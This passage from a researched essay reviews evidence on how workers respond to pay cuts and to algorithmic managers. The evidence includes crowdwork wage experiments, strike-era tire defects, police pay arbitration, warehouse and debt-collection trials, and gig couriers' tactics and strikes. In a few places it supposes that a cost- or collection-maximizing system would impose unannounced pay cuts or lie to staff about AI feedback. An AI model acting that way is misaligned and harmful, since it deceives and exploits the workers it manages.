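| 3 cents, because people get faster after three paragraphs | 25 | 68% |
| 3 cents, because some other workers accept it | 25 | 64% |
| 3 cents, because the employer wants to pay as little as possible | 23 | 30% |
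| 3 cents on the label, with no question about continuing | 26 | 100% |

The groups are too small for fine comparisons, but when Chen and Horton pooled them, the two reasonable explanations raised acceptance by about 31 percentage points compared with the greedy explanation or none. Every offer was 3 cents, so they conclude that workers cared about fairness as well as money. That fits the research on procedural justice, but workers who learned that the work gets faster may instead have accepted because they expected the fourth paragraph to take less time.

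Chen and Horton also describe a study of two factories that temporarily cut pay by 15%. Theft rose in both, but it rose less in the one where the chief executive spent over an hour explaining the cut and answering questions. Two factories are too few to prove much, but the explanation took little time, and a payroll program would have no basis for recommending it.

The last row of the table is the strongest evidence in the table against the hope that software will learn to treat people well by trial and error. Those workers went straight to a fourth paragraph, which showed the lower price and a button for stopping, with no announcement of the cut. All 26 typed it, a higher share than among those offered the full 10 cents. They may have assumed, as employees often do, that they should keep working until someone told them to stop, or they may have worried about losing their pay for the first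 three paragraphs. An optimizer that tried all these wordings would choose the unannounced cut, because it got the work done for 70% less and no worker quit. Its records would not include what those workers thought of the employer or whether they would work for it again.

A later, much larger experiment on the same site tested whether a raise does as much good as an equal cut does harm. In *Asymmetric labor-supply responses to wage changes*, Doerrenberg, Duncan and Löffler (2023) paid workers 15 cents for each of the first six images of German text they transcribed. The researchers then raised the rate to 18 cents, left it unchanged or cut it to 12 cents, without giving anyone a reason. Among workers whose pay stayed the same, 14% quit at that point. The raise lowered this share by 8.5 percentage points, and the cut increased it by 17.8.

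The cut had about twice the effect of the raise on quitting. But only 14% of people would have quit anyway, so no raise could have lowered quitting by 17.8 points. The evidence is also weaker for total output. Workers transcribed an average of 13.4 images at constant pay, 14.6 after a raise and 11.0 after a cut, and a test of those averages could not rule out that raises and cuts had equal effects. The asymmetry also need not come from resentment. Doerrenberg and colleagues think their results best fit a standard economic model in which each extra dollar matters less to people the more they have.

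Accuracy stayed at about 97% in all three groups, so the employer's records would show cheaper images of the same quality, but fewer per worker. That drop in output is a small loss on Mechanical Turk, because someone else can transcribe the next image. A business that has to recruit and train each replacement would lose more.

Piecework also discourages people from reacting quietly by slowing down, since they would earn less. Doerrenberg and colleagues contrast their results with an experiment in which a library paid students for a fixed period of work. In that experiment, a pay cut reduced effort, while a raise had no effect. A program with only the library's timesheets would have recorded the lower wage bill and the same number of hours, but not the drop in effort.

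### Tires made during a dispute

In January 1994 the tire company Bridgestone/Firestone demanded that its union accept 12-hour shifts that rotated between day and night, 30% lower pay for new hires and two fewer weeks of vacation for senior workers. The contract expired in April, and in July workers struck at several plants, including one in Decatur, Illinois. The company hired replacements at 30% below the union rate. The union called off the strike in May 1995, but the company kept the replacements and took the strikers back gradually. The two groups worked side by side, and the union got no new contract until December 1996.

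In 2000 the company recalled 14.4 million tires after many had come apart on the road. The recall and the lawsuits made its internal data public, and *Strikes, Scabs and Tread Separations* (Krueger and Mas, 2002) used the data to compare Decatur's tires with tires of the same size from plants in Canada and North Carolina. Four years after production, tires made in Decatur during the dispute were at least 15 times as likely as those from the other plants to have led to a claim for damage or injury. This comparison is crude because Decatur might have been a worse plant anyway. When Krueger and Mas allowed for its record in calmer years, and for the number, age and type of the tires, the dispute was still associated with more than four times as many claims.

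The replacements' inexperience doesn't fit the timing of the defects. Complaints were high for tires made in early 1994, when the regular workers were still building them and the company was demanding concessions. They were fairly low for tires made early in the strike, including months when many of the replacements were at work. They peaked for tires made in late 1995 and early 1996, when returning strikers and replacements shared the plant. Long shifts don't explain the timing well either. Complaints first rose for tires made before the company introduced those shifts, and the shifts continued after the settlement, though without the rotation, while defects fell.

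Krueger and Mas estimate that the excess defects killed more than 40 people. They call their evidence circumstantial. They suspect friction between the two groups of workers, or ill will built up during the dispute, but they can't rule out laxer inspection. They also studied this company only because something had gone badly wrong there, so the case can't show how often disputes damage quality.

A system that minimized labor costs would have recorded the savings at once. Pay for some jobs fell by $5.34 an hour, and the plant ran day and night. The system might also have detected low output and high scrap, since the plant manager later testified that output was below target and scrap above it. But it would have missed the bad tires that left the plant, because tires were most likely to fail when they were about five years old and the company did not closely monitor claims for safety problems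 until July 2000. The company's own laboratory tests could have given an earlier warning. A machine ran each tire at increasing speed until it burst, and Decatur tires made during the dispute failed sooner than others. But all of them met the standard for their speed rating, so a system that stored only "pass" or "fail" would not have recorded the difference.

### Police officers who lost a pay case

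New Jersey did not allow its police to strike. Between 1978 and 1996, when a police union and a town could not agree on pay, each normally submitted a final offer and an arbitrator had to choose one of the two. The towns offered raises of 6.11% on average and the unions asked for 7.65%. Officers who lost usually still got a raise, only about one and a half percentage points smaller than the one they wanted.

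Mas (2006), in *Pay, Reference Points, and Police Performance*, studied 383 of these cases. Towns where the union won had looked much like the other towns before the rulings, so the rulings worked somewhat like a random draw. In the months after, police who had won solved 12% more crimes by arrest than police who had lost, though some of that gap may come from extra effort by the winners. More arrests don't always mean better policing, since police can arrest people for poor reasons, but reported crime was also 5.5% higher after a loss than after a win. Courts in the losing towns jailed fewer of the suspects arrested and gave shorter sentences, which may mean that officers there gave prosecutors less help.

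When officers lost a pay dispute, their performance fell more the further the award was below their demand. Two police forces could therefore get the same raise and react differently because one had asked for more. Payroll data include the raise officers received but not the raise they had asked for, so a program trained on those data would lack a number that helped predict the reaction.

A single town would also have trouble noticing the loss. The average police union in Mas's data had 43 members. If each earned a hypothetical $40,000, a town that won would save about $26,000 a year and could see the exact amount in its budget. A town of average size solved around 26 crimes a month, so the difference between winning and losing comes to about three of them. Monthly figures can vary that much by chance, and Mas could detect the effect only by combining hundreds of cases.

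How long such reactions last seems to depend on the circumstances. The police results cover months, but Chen and Horton cite a study of airline pilots that found only a modest, short-lived increase in late flights after large pay cuts. Many of the airlines were bankrupt or close to it, and the pilots may have thought the cuts were fair.

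## Experiments comparing algorithmic and human managers

Experiments on whether workers respond better or worse to software managers have had conflicting results. Warehouse workers in China picked goods at least 15% more efficiently when they thought an algorithm was assigning their tasks. Debt collectors at an Asian finance company brought in 5% less money when they thought an AI was reviewing their calls. Researchers found no difference among workers on Mechanical Turk.

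Replacing a manager with software usually changes both who workers think is deciding and what the decisions are. If output then falls, the cause may be a social reaction to being managed by a machine or the software's lack of the managers' soft information. Some experiments are easier to interpret because they change only who appears to decide.

### The same decision under a different name

Warehouse pickers walk the aisles collecting items for shipping from a list of about 20. Some lists are harder than others because the items are heavy or far apart. According to Delve's *The trust-building power of task-assignment algorithms*, an article from McGill University, pickers worry that managers assign the lists unfairly.

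Bai, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *The Impacts of Algorithmic Work Assignment on Fairness Perceptions and Productivity*, ran a 15-day trial at a warehouse of the online retailer Alibaba. Half the pickers got their lists of items to collect from a person. The other half scanned a bar code and got theirs from a machine, which made it appear that an algorithm had chosen them. The same rule assigned the lists in both groups. The pickers who thought an algorithm was choosing rated the process as fairer by about one standard deviation, which would put a typical rating from their group above roughly five in six of the other group's ratings. They also worked 16% to 18% more efficiently, although they were paid by the hour and probably gained nothing by going faster.

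UCLA Anderson Review's *Startling Productivity Leap* notes that only 50 workers took part, but they completed nearly 4,500 lists. The biggest gains came from the workers most sensitive to fairness at work. The effect lasted beyond the first day, and a second experiment with different pickers gave similar results.

The 16% to 18% difference, though, compares two new arrangements. Before the experiment, pickers took a printed list from a pile on a table, so no manager was choosing for them. The algorithm may have made people faster, or having a person hand out the lists may have made them slower. A warehouse that already uses a pile of lists might gain much less from the software.

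*Toward human-centered AI management* (Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2024) also compared algorithmic and human managers, in a study of 504 workers on Mechanical Turk. The workers took a 100-question personality test and knew that they would get a $1.30 bonus only if their manager judged that they had taken it seriously. About half expected a researcher to judge them, and the rest expected an algorithm. About 64% of each group took the test seriously. The next day, 363 of the workers came back for the verdict, and the researchers deliberately gave half of them the wrong one. Workers who had taken the test seriously but wrongly lost the bonus thought this was unfair, but they didn't mind more when the mistake came from the algorithm than when it came from the researcher.

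People expect to mind an AI manager much more than these workers did. The same researchers surveyed 488 people in the UK, and 66% disapproved of replacing human managers with AI. Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan think that people who only imagine an AI manager underestimate how well they would adapt, and that they are also influenced by mostly negative news coverage. An employer who polled staff in advance might therefore hear more opposition than it would later face. Studies of companies that already use such systems can understate opposition, because the workers who hated the software may have left and those who stayed may be afraid to criticize it.

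*Algorithm Aversion in Prosocial Tasks* (Abel, Dawi and colleagues, 2026) found that some people put in less effort when they expected an AI to rate their work. The researchers asked 1,491 American volunteers to write a message encouraging people to donate to a food bank, and timed the writing. Some volunteers expected a group of people to rate the message, and others expected an AI to do it. The volunteers had also said how high a priority the government should give to food shortages. Among the half who gave it a lower priority, those who expected the AI wrote for 36 to 40 seconds less, a drop of 11% to 14%. Among the other half, the researchers detected no effect. Paying people for good messages made them write for longer but did not close the gap.

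The volunteers rated the AI as less fair and less transparent than human judges, and above all as worse at recognizing a good message. When Abel and colleagues controlled for that last belief, the loss of effort among the less committed volunteers shrank by about a quarter. Some people may therefore have tried less because they doubted the AI would recognize good work, but most of the loss remains unexplained. The researchers also told one group that the AI favored sympathetic and relatable messages. This changed what those volunteers believed about the AI's criteria but didn't make them try harder.

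A week later, the volunteers learned whether their message had scored above or below the median. Among unpaid volunteers with low scores, those scored by the AI then spent about 20% less time on a second task than those scored by people, although this estimate is imprecise. Donors may also react, since 30% of the people who rated the messages said they would be less likely to give to an organization that used AI to choose its appeals, and 3% said they would be more likely to.

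People may react more strongly to surveillance than to evaluation. Schlund and Zitek reported in 2024 that people felt less autonomous under algorithmic surveillance than under human surveillance, and that they resisted algorithmic surveillance more.

Employers can also control people by setting a minimum target. In *Performance consequences of automated workplace control*, Dorner and Fellner-Röhling (2025) had 244 people, nearly all students, act as workers and paired each with someone acting as an employer. The workers had 90 seconds to drag on-screen sliders to their midpoints and earned a small amount for each one. In some rounds they had to reach a minimum number or earn nothing. The employer decided whether the minimum applied in some pairs, while in others a program decided for the employer by what was in fact a coin toss.

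When employers imposed the minimum, workers placed about 2.4 more sliders, on an average of around 28, than when employers chose not to. When the program imposed it, output hardly changed. Workers who faced a minimum did equally well whoever had imposed it, so the results don't show that people respond to a human boss and ignore a machine. Instead, workers whose employer had chosen not to impose a minimum placed about two fewer sliders than everyone else, perhaps because they relaxed when a person let them off. The statistical evidence for this difference is weak, and the employers chose when to impose the minimum, so the comparison is less clean than a fully random one.

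Workers said that a minimum set by their employer made them less motivated, but they produced more under it. These employers would have misjudged the minimum's effect on output if they had relied on a questionnaire.

Afterwards, each worker could send some money to the same employer, who received three times the amount and could return part of it. Workers who had faced a minimum were less likely to send anything. Dorner and Fellner-Röhling detected no difference between workers whose minimum was imposed by the employer and those whose minimum was imposed by the program. Only 23 people sent nothing, so the evidence is weak, but it suggests that workers may hold a manager responsible for rules that software chose.

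### Better feedback, less trust

Firms usually buy management software because they expect it to do a better job than a person. In *The Janus face of artificial intelligence feedback*, Tong, Jia and colleagues (2021) measured that gain separately from workers' reaction to the software. For a month, a large finance company gave 265 new employees daily feedback on their calls to collect overdue loans. An AI wrote the feedback for half of them, and experienced managers wrote it for the other half. The company separately chose at random whether to tell each employee that the feedback came from an AI or from a manager, so it misled about half of them. The table shows the average daily amount collected per employee in each group, in local currency.

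| | Told it came from an AI | Told it came from a manager |
|---|---|---|
| An AI wrote the feedback | 11,212 | 11,882 |
| A manager wrote the feedback | 9,994 | 10,489 |

AI feedback raised collections by 12.9% on average, while telling people that feedback came from an AI lowered them by 5.4%. The AI identified about 24 mistakes per email, compared with 11 for the managers, even though the company limited both to five calls per employee a day. But employees learned less from the AI's feedback when they knew its source. By the last week of the month, those who thought a manager had written it had stopped making about 18 of their first-week mistakes, compared with 14 for those who knew the truth. Employees who thought the feedback came from an AI trusted it less and worried more about losing their jobs to AI.

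Switching from managers to AI and telling the staff would have raised collections by about 7%, from 10,489 to 11,212. A firm that saw only those two figures might conclude that nobody minded, even though the staff's reaction had eliminated nearly half of the possible gain. A system that maximized collections and could choose what to tell the staff would lie to them about the switch, at least until somebody found out.

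The harm from the AI label was smaller among people who had been at the company longer. But all of them were still on probation and none had been there for more than seven months, so it is uncertain how experienced staff would have reacted.

### Lower pay without protest

Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation*, built a workplace inside Minecraft, a video game in which players dig up materials and turn them into tools. The 382 workers already played the game, so they had some idea of how good they were. They tried three times to make an iron pickaxe, with ten minutes for each attempt. After each attempt, a manager rated each worker as a beginner, intermediate or advanced player, and the rating set the worker's bonus at 0, 20 or 50 cents. Workers always knew whether their manager was a person or an AI.

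The experiment had two AI managers. One used rules, based on human-defined principles, about how quickly a worker completed the steps toward a pickaxe. The other had learned from online workers' ratings of videos of people playing. Some of the human managers saw a recommendation from the rule-based AI before they decided.

| Who rated the workers | Beginner | Intermediate | Advanced | Average bonus |
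|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human manager | 23% | 32% | 46% | 29 cents |
| Human manager with AI advice | 17% | 52% | 31% | 26 cents |
| Rule-based AI | 11% | 88% | 1% | 18 cents |
| AI trained on videos | 47% | 52% | 1% | 11 cents |
| Workers rating themselves | 8% | 61% | 31% | 28 cents, if this had set their pay |

The rule-based AI paid workers about 40% less than the human managers did, but Dong and colleagues detected no loss of motivation or perceived fairness. Workers under the AI trained on videos were paid about 60% less, felt less motivated, and thought they were treated less fairly.

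Under human managers, workers thought a rating was much fairer if it matched or beat their rating of themselves. Under the rule-based AI, this difference was less than half as large. Dong and colleagues suggest that people take a low rating from a machine less personally, because they don't think it intends any disrespect. Their evidence is indirect, since it comes from workers whose human manager delivered a rating after seeing the AI's advice. These workers' sense of fairness again depended on whether the rating met their expectations. The researchers warn that employers could exploit this tolerance to cut pay without provoking protest.

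The table suggests another possible explanation, which is that workers may have cared more about getting no bonus than about missing the top rate. The rule-based AI saved money by almost never giving the top rating, but it left fewer people with no bonus than the human managers did. The harsher AI left 47% with no bonus.

The rule-based AI in the Minecraft experiment gave workers little to compare their pay with except their own opinion of their skill. Nobody in the experiment saw their rate of pay fall, and the workers who averaged 18 cents probably didn't know that human managers were paying 29. By contrast, the Mechanical Turk workers who refused to continue for 3 cents had just earned 10 cents for the same task, and New Jersey's police officers reacted to the gap between the raise they got and the raise they had asked for.

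The experiment also can't rule out a modest loss of motivation under the rule-based AI. The harsher AI lowered motivation by 0.14 in the units of the researchers' analysis. The plausible range for the rule-based AI ran from a fall of 0.20 to a rise of 0.05, so it may have done as much harm. The researchers measured motivation by asking workers four questions about enjoyment, effort, pressure and choice, and the answers may not match how hard they worked.

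Both AI managers appeared as robots with the same label, so the label alone did not make people accept low pay. But the two also judged workers differently, so the lower pay may not be why people reacted worse to one of them.

### Missing information or hurt feelings

In Peru, software took over a decision that managers had made using what they knew about their staff. *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) studies the national environmental enforcement agency, where legal analysts prepare cases against firms accused of breaking environmental rules. In 2023 the agency hired dozens of temporary analysts to help clear a large backlog of cases.

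The agency's program shuffled the cases at random and divided them evenly among the analysts in each sector, such as mining or fishing. It then worked out which cases each analyst had time for, putting those close to their legal deadline first, and drew up a timetable. The program repeated this 100 times, and the agency used the version that would finish the most cases by the end of the year. The calculation included how complex each case was but not how good each analyst was. The agency could hardly have included every analyst's ability, since it had yet to hire 34 of them when it ran the program.

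Ferreira and Cermeño León compared 56 analysts who worked from the program's lists with 39 whose managers assigned their cases. The program first produced lists for everyone. To make the comparison fair, the agency then erased the second group's lists and asked managers to divide the same cases among those analysts.

By December 31, the managers' group had finished 44% of its cases and the program's group 38%. After adjusting for differences between the groups, Ferreira and Cermeño León estimate that the program lowered the completion rate by about 5 percentage points. The evidence for this is only suggestive. If the program had made no difference, a gap at least this large would have appeared about 7% of the time, and the estimate without full adjustment is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The researchers found no difference in fines or in how often firms appealed.

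The managers tended to give complex cases to experienced analysts. In their group, a case on an experienced analyst's list was 15 percentage points more likely to be complex than one on a less experienced analyst's list. In the program's group, the difference was 3 points. Most of the lost output came from complex cases. The program's group was about 10 points behind the managers' group on complex cases and less than one point behind on simple ones, although this pattern is weaker in another version of the analysis.

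Ferreira and Cermeño León did not measure morale, so they can't exclude it as a cause. The program made workloads more equal, which might have pleased overloaded analysts, but the researchers found that its effect was no different in teams with very unequal workloads. Other details also suggest that resentment was not the main problem. Analysts with the program's lists started their cases as promptly as the others, and a general loss of goodwill would probably have slowed the simple cases too. Both groups got their lists as Excel spreadsheets, as they always had, so the change may not have been very visible.

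The agency had records of its analysts' experience that the program missed, and a better program could have used them for everyone already on the staff. But managers also knew who wrote well and who was reliable under pressure, which the program's data did not include. Once the researchers adjusted for case difficulty, experienced analysts were no more likely than others to finish on time, so the managers may have been using experience together with other knowledge about their staff.

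An employer who confuses missing information with a social reaction is likely to choose the wrong remedy. If the Peruvian agency had blamed morale, it might have held meetings to explain the program while complex cases kept going to beginners. To deal with missing information, it would have to record more of what managers know or let them change the lists. At Alibaba, better data about the pickers could not have closed the gap, because the same rule already assigned both groups' lists. Each problem can also worsen the other. For example, a beginner who keeps getting cases that are too hard may well become discouraged.

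The finance company's experiment separated the effect of a decision from the effect of who people thought made it by lying to half the staff. An employer could do this without deceiving anyone by asking managers to write down what they would have decided for everyone, then looking only at the tasks where the program made the same choice. If people managed by the program do worse even on those tasks, the choice itself is probably not the reason.

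Managers also made better use of the program's advice than the program did alone. The agency showed the program's suggested completion dates for only some cases. Showing a date raised on-time completion by about 4 percentage points, and most of that gain was in the managers' group. However, the managers had an advantage they would not normally have, because the program had taken over many of their analysts and they could give more thought to the rest.

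### What might reconcile the results

Workers' reactions to an algorithmic manager probably depend a good deal on what they expect from a human one. Alibaba's pickers worried about favoritism, and an algorithm seemed to remove that worry. The debt collectors' human reviewers had no say over promotions or dismissals, and the judges of the fundraising messages were strangers, so people in both experiments had less reason to worry about favoritism. If this is right, workers should be most receptive to software where managers have the worst reputations. None of these experiments tested that by varying what people expected of their manager.

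The type of task might matter too. Distributing similar pick lists seems more like a job for a machine than judging whether a message is moving. This difference fits the results from Alibaba and from the volunteers, but not from Mechanical Turk. Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan chose a judgment that people generally think software makes badly, and their workers behaved the same under both managers.

Telling people an AI is involved may do more harm when they see AI as a threat to their jobs. The debt collectors were on probation at a company that was bringing in AI, and some feared it would replace them. Mechanical Turk workers taking a single personality test did not have a comparable job at risk.

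The effect of severity is less clear. People reacted worse to the harsher of the two Minecraft managers. But in the slider experiment, a minimum of 26 had no more effect on output than a minimum of 4, although workers thought the higher minimum was less fair and less kind.

An average effect can also obscure differences in how people react. Abel and colleagues found no clear effect of the AI on unpaid volunteers as a whole, because only the less committed half showed a loss. Two firms could install the same system and get different results because one had more committed staff. The experiments are so few, and differ in so many ways, that any of these explanations could fit the results by chance.

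### What isolated workers can't show

Most of the participants worked for less than an hour and had no contact with anyone else under the same manager.

| Experiment | Length | Contact among workers |
|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | 15 days | Worked in the same warehouse |
| Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan | About 15 minutes, with the verdict a day later | Strangers online |
| Abel and colleagues | About 10 minutes, with a second task a week later | Strangers online |
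| Tong and colleagues | One month | Same company, which barred them from sharing feedback |
| Dorner and Fellner-Röhling | About 40 minutes | Took part online, each paired with one employer |
| Dong and colleagues | About 40 minutes | Could not communicate with each other |
| Ferreira and Cermeño León | About five months | Colleagues at the same agency |

A forty-minute experiment can measure effort on a task, but it can't show whether people get used to an AI manager or become steadily more resentful. It also reveals little about quitting, since nobody left even during the month-long experiment at the finance company. Some everyday losses appear only when people have coworkers. For example, Abel and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Granulo and colleagues in which people under algorithmic managers offered less help to their coworkers.

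Isolation also stops workers from comparing pay. At a real firm, someone earning 18 cents would probably soon learn that a friend with a human manager was getting 29, and would then see the 18 cents as a pay cut.

Collective protest is the hardest response to study this way. An isolated worker never sees anyone else protest, so such an experiment can detect only people with a threshold of 0, who would protest alone. Granovetter's crowd of 100 has one such person. Researchers who tested its members separately would record one protest and have no sign that the other 99 would have joined if they had all been together.

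Alibaba's pickers and Peru's analysts who worked under the algorithm could presumably talk to colleagues who did not. If a grievance about the algorithm had spread to everyone, it would have lowered output in both groups, and the difference between them would have understated the harm. Researchers can avoid this with cluster randomization, assigning whole sites or teams to the new system, as Gap's experiment did with most of its stores. This takes many sites, because a difference between only two warehouses might be due to the warehouses themselves rather than the system. All seven of these experiments assigned individuals or pairs instead.

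## Gig platforms: interviews, surveys and strikes

Ride-hailing drivers and delivery couriers mostly work alone, but they have more contact with each other than participants in most experiments on algorithmic managers. They wait outside the same restaurants, share screenshots in group chats and sometimes log off together. Most platforms treat them as self-employed, so they can also turn down work or switch to a competitor mid-shift. This makes gig work useful for studying how reactions spread, but the reactions are hard to measure there because the software usually manages everyone, which leaves no comparison group.

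### From the first order to a closed account

When a customer orders a meal, the platform's software offers the job to a nearby courier, based on distance, estimated delivery time and how long the kitchen needs. The courier has a short time to accept or decline. *Algorithmic management and worker agency* (Dasgupta, Carbery and colleagues, 2026) describes this process and the tactics that couriers use against it. Ride-hailing works in much the same way.

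The simplest response is to decline a job. A courier might turn down a long ride for £4, hoping for a better one or for the same job to return at a higher fee. Keeping several apps open makes this less risky, because a competing platform may offer something better. But platforms record how often people decline, and earlier studies found that couriers who declined often or delivered late got less work.

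Pay usually combines a base fee, an amount for distance and the customer's tip. Many platforms also raise the fee when an area has too few workers, which is called surge pricing. Surge pricing relies on workers moving toward higher pay, so these optimizers do account for some of people's reactions. But a simple version doesn't account for workers creating the shortage themselves. For example, a group of couriers goes offline in one area, the software detects a shortage and raises the fee, and the group logs back on to collect it.

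Suppose a courier normally delivers three meals an hour at £4 each and earns £12. If she and her colleagues log off for 20 minutes and the fee rises to £7, she delivers only two meals that hour but earns £14. If the platform caps the fee at £5.50, she earns £11 and would have done better to keep working. She can't raise the fee alone, because one missing courier hardly affects it, so the couriers have to trust each other to stay offline while it rises.

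Drivers have for years gone offline when prices are low to wait for higher ones. *Price Cycles in Ridesharing Platforms* (2022) cites a 2019 video about a drivers' "surge club" and a 2021 news report on DoorDash workers who gamed the company's algorithm to raise their pay. The paper's mathematical model shows that going offline in this way can be an equilibrium, meaning that no driver gains by being the only one to stop, but that in a busy enough market it lowers drivers' total earnings. The remedy in the model is a minimum price, which gives drivers less reason to wait for a better one.

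After the job, the customer often rates the worker. Drawing on a decade of research and on surveys from 2017 to 2023 by the International Labour Organization (ILO), a UN agency, Williams and Rani (2026) report in *Resilience through resistance* that good ratings can bring more work. Bad ratings can lead a platform to deactivate the worker's account, sometimes automatically and with no clear way to appeal. Yet a customer may give a low rating because of traffic or to avoid paying. In the ILO's surveys, 19% of taxi drivers and 15% of delivery workers had experienced a deactivation, but those figures don't show how many deactivations were mistakes.

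Some workers respond by buying reviews or sharing accounts. Others put up with abuse from customers because they are afraid of a bad rating.

Williams and Rani argue that platforms attract workers with bonuses and flexible hours, then tighten control once workers depend on the platforms. For example, women in Indian beauty parlors joined platforms partly because they expected technology to be fairer, but the platforms later took away much of their flexibility. Alibaba's warehouse pickers also thought an algorithm was fairer than a person, but the company did not later use it to worsen their conditions.

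### Working out the rules

Platforms reveal little about how their formulas work, so workers test them and compare results. In an early study of Uber, Mareike Möhlmann and her co-authors interviewed drivers in London and New York and read their posts on an online forum. Drivers tried to guess how the software made decisions, and some used the forum to arrange to log off together. Mohammad Jarrahi and Will Sutherland studied Upwork, a website where freelancers sell services such as design and programming. These freelancers also tried to understand, get around and manipulate the algorithms, although they had more choice over their tasks and terms than couriers do.

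In *How Platform Workers Contest Algorithmic Management*, Jiang, Wiener and colleagues found that Uber drivers' responses to algorithmic control depended on whether they understood the algorithm, had other sources of work, and had some way to make themselves heard, such as a network of other drivers. Tighter control did not automatically produce more resistance. The researchers used software to find recurring topics in several sources of data about the drivers, and also coded the material by hand.

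Drivers with these resources could exploit the system by accepting jobs selectively or using loopholes, reduce their dependence on Uber, or confront the company through complaints and protests. Martin Adam, one of the researchers, says in the University of Göttingen's *When the algorithm becomes the boss* that a lack of resistance does not mean consent, because drivers have unequal resources. Two drivers may be equally angry about a fare cut, but if only one has a second app and savings, Uber's data may show only that driver's reaction. Adam also thinks confrontation can have more lasting effects than loopholes if it leads to new regulation, because Uber eventually closes the loopholes.

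The researchers worked with Rideshare Drivers United, a drivers' organization. This probably gave them good access to drivers who contest Uber's decisions, but those drivers are unlikely to be typical. The study is therefore better evidence of how drivers resist than of how common resistance is.

Gaming the app may even help a platform keep its workers. *How Platform Workers Contest Algorithmic Management* summarizes Lindsey Cameron's 2024 study of ride-hailing drivers, which found that some followed the app's suggestions and others manipulated the data it received. Both groups felt skilled and in control, and Cameron concluded that this aligned them with the platform's goals. If she is right, a platform that closes every loophole might lose some drivers who enjoyed finding them.

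Surveys can reach people who never join a drivers' group. *Algorithmic surveillance and workers’ compliance* (van Zoonen, von Bonsdorff and van der Heijden, 2025) surveyed 435 European workers who do paid tasks online, in three waves. Workers who perceived more algorithmic surveillance had less trust, thought they were treated less fairly and worried more about privacy. These views were in turn linked to whether they intended to comply with, alter or resist the surveillance. The links with trust and fairness were stronger among workers who felt the system took their data out of context, which suggests missing soft information can itself cause resentment.

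Collecting data in waves helps show which change came first. But surveillance wasn't randomly assigned, and people who already distrust a platform may notice more of it. The survey also asked about intentions, which can be a poor guide to behavior. In the slider experiment described earlier, workers said that an employer's minimum target made them less motivated, but they produced more under it.

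### What platform managers notice

Dasgupta and colleagues wanted to know what happens to these reactions inside the companies. Between July 2023 and April 2024, they held 37 interviews with 17 current and former managers, including engineers, data scientists and operations staff, from ten food and grocery delivery platforms.

The 17 managers were not a random sample. The researchers identified 89 people, 73 of whom accepted an invitation to connect on LinkedIn, but only nine of those agreed to an interview. The other eight managers came through personal contacts and referrals. Ten of the 17 worked for the same company or had recently left it, so many of the details below may describe one company's practices.

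Managers said they often discovered a new tactic by luck. Their data might show that a courier had completed an implausible number of orders or kept attracting complaints, but not what tactic the courier had used. One manager said problems were hard to see within a week or two. Some tactics became visible only after couriers across a whole market had adopted them.

The managers then had to distinguish between gaming (such as faking a GPS location), fraud (such as keeping a customer's meal) and strikes. The difference wasn't always obvious from the data. One manager said that if couriers stopped work without notice, the company might assume that a competitor was paying more. A company that made this mistake could offer a bonus for the evening and never learn why the couriers were striking.

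Once managers identified a tactic, they usually changed the software to block it. The table gives their examples and the likely effects on other people.

| What couriers did | What platforms did | Who else it affected |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected orders to push up the fee | Set a maximum fee | Any courier whose fee would have gone higher |
| Marked meals as delivered but kept them | Required a two-digit code at handover | Honest couriers, who had to spend time getting the code |
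| Faked their GPS location | Updated the app and planned a code to scan at the restaurant | Couriers who had never faked anything |
| Rented, swapped or duplicated accounts | Required regular face scans | Everyone using the app |
| Went on strike | Temporarily removed some restaurants | Restaurants and customers |

The handover code seems to have worked well. A manager said couriers had falsely marked about 2% of orders as delivered, and the code cut that rate to a tenth. Platforms also punished individual couriers, typically with a notice, then a warning, a temporary block and finally a permanent one. At one company, a few offenses could cost a courier an entire bonus, and a manager said this penalty had greatly reduced gaming and fraud.

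Dasgupta and colleagues argue that couriers end up testing the platforms' software for free. Couriers find the gaps, the platform closes them, and the new rules apply to everyone. Platforms therefore do respond to couriers' reactions, but mostly treat them as faults to remove. For example, a maximum fee stops couriers from forcing the price up but does nothing about the low fee that may have led them to try.

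How much couriers lose in this way is less certain. One manager mentioned a maximum fee of £45, though he said the limit could differ between cities. That is far above what a normal delivery pays, so it would prevent only extreme cases. Dasgupta and colleagues also suggest that workers' freedom may shrink as platforms close more loopholes. But they did not follow any platform over several years, and managers, one of whom called it a game of "cat and mouse," told them that couriers kept finding new ones.

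Platforms didn't always want to close the gaps that allowed fraud. A manager recalled that in 2015 and 2016 his company knew about a lot of fraud and ignored it because the business was growing. Another said anti-fraud teams still clashed with the heads of national operations, whose targets were based on growth.

Strikes were different because, as one manager put it, "the algorithm can't fix that." Some companies negotiated with couriers' representatives, and one had a special team for it. Managers also had ways to limit the damage. If too few couriers were working, an automatic "circuit breaker" could hide a busy restaurant chain from customers so that they didn't place orders nobody would deliver. One company also stopped updating its software during strikes, because an unrelated failure might have led to headlines about riders bringing down the platform.

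A strike could cost a company little directly. One manager estimated that a strike just before Valentine's Day had cost his company about 13,000 (he didn't give the currency), which he called "peanuts." He was more worried about the company's reputation with investors. Dasgupta and colleagues conclude that strikes may still win more concessions than secretly gaming the system, because a company that sees an open protest has a reason to talk.

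Managers could also be wrong about strikes. The same manager said strikes would never happen in the Middle East because of strict regulations, but Deliveroo riders in Dubai had gone on strike in 2022, and the company withdrew a planned pay cut.

### India's delivery strikes

In India, apps such as Blinkit, Zepto and Swiggy's Instamart built their business on delivering groceries in about ten minutes. Couriers said the speed put them in danger on the road. Inc42's *Delivery Platforms Log Record Festive Orders Despite Gig Workers’ Strike* reports complaints that the fee per order kept falling and often didn't cover fuel and repairs. Unions wanted the ten-minute option removed and the old pay structure restored.

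Gig workers' unions called a strike for December 25, 2025. The strike caused brief, local disruptions, according to IANS's *Swiggy, Zomato hike delivery incentives amid nationwide gig workers’ strike call*. The unions said the companies did not respond, and called a second strike for New Year's Eve, one of the busiest nights of the year.

This time the companies offered more money. NDTV's *Gig Workers' Strike Call Fails To Chill New Year's Eve Delivery Rush* reports that Zomato, a food delivery app, offered 120 to 150 rupees (about $1.50) per order between 6 p.m. and midnight. It also suspended penalties for declining or canceling orders. Swiggy raised its incentives too, and both companies said they did this every year during festive periods.

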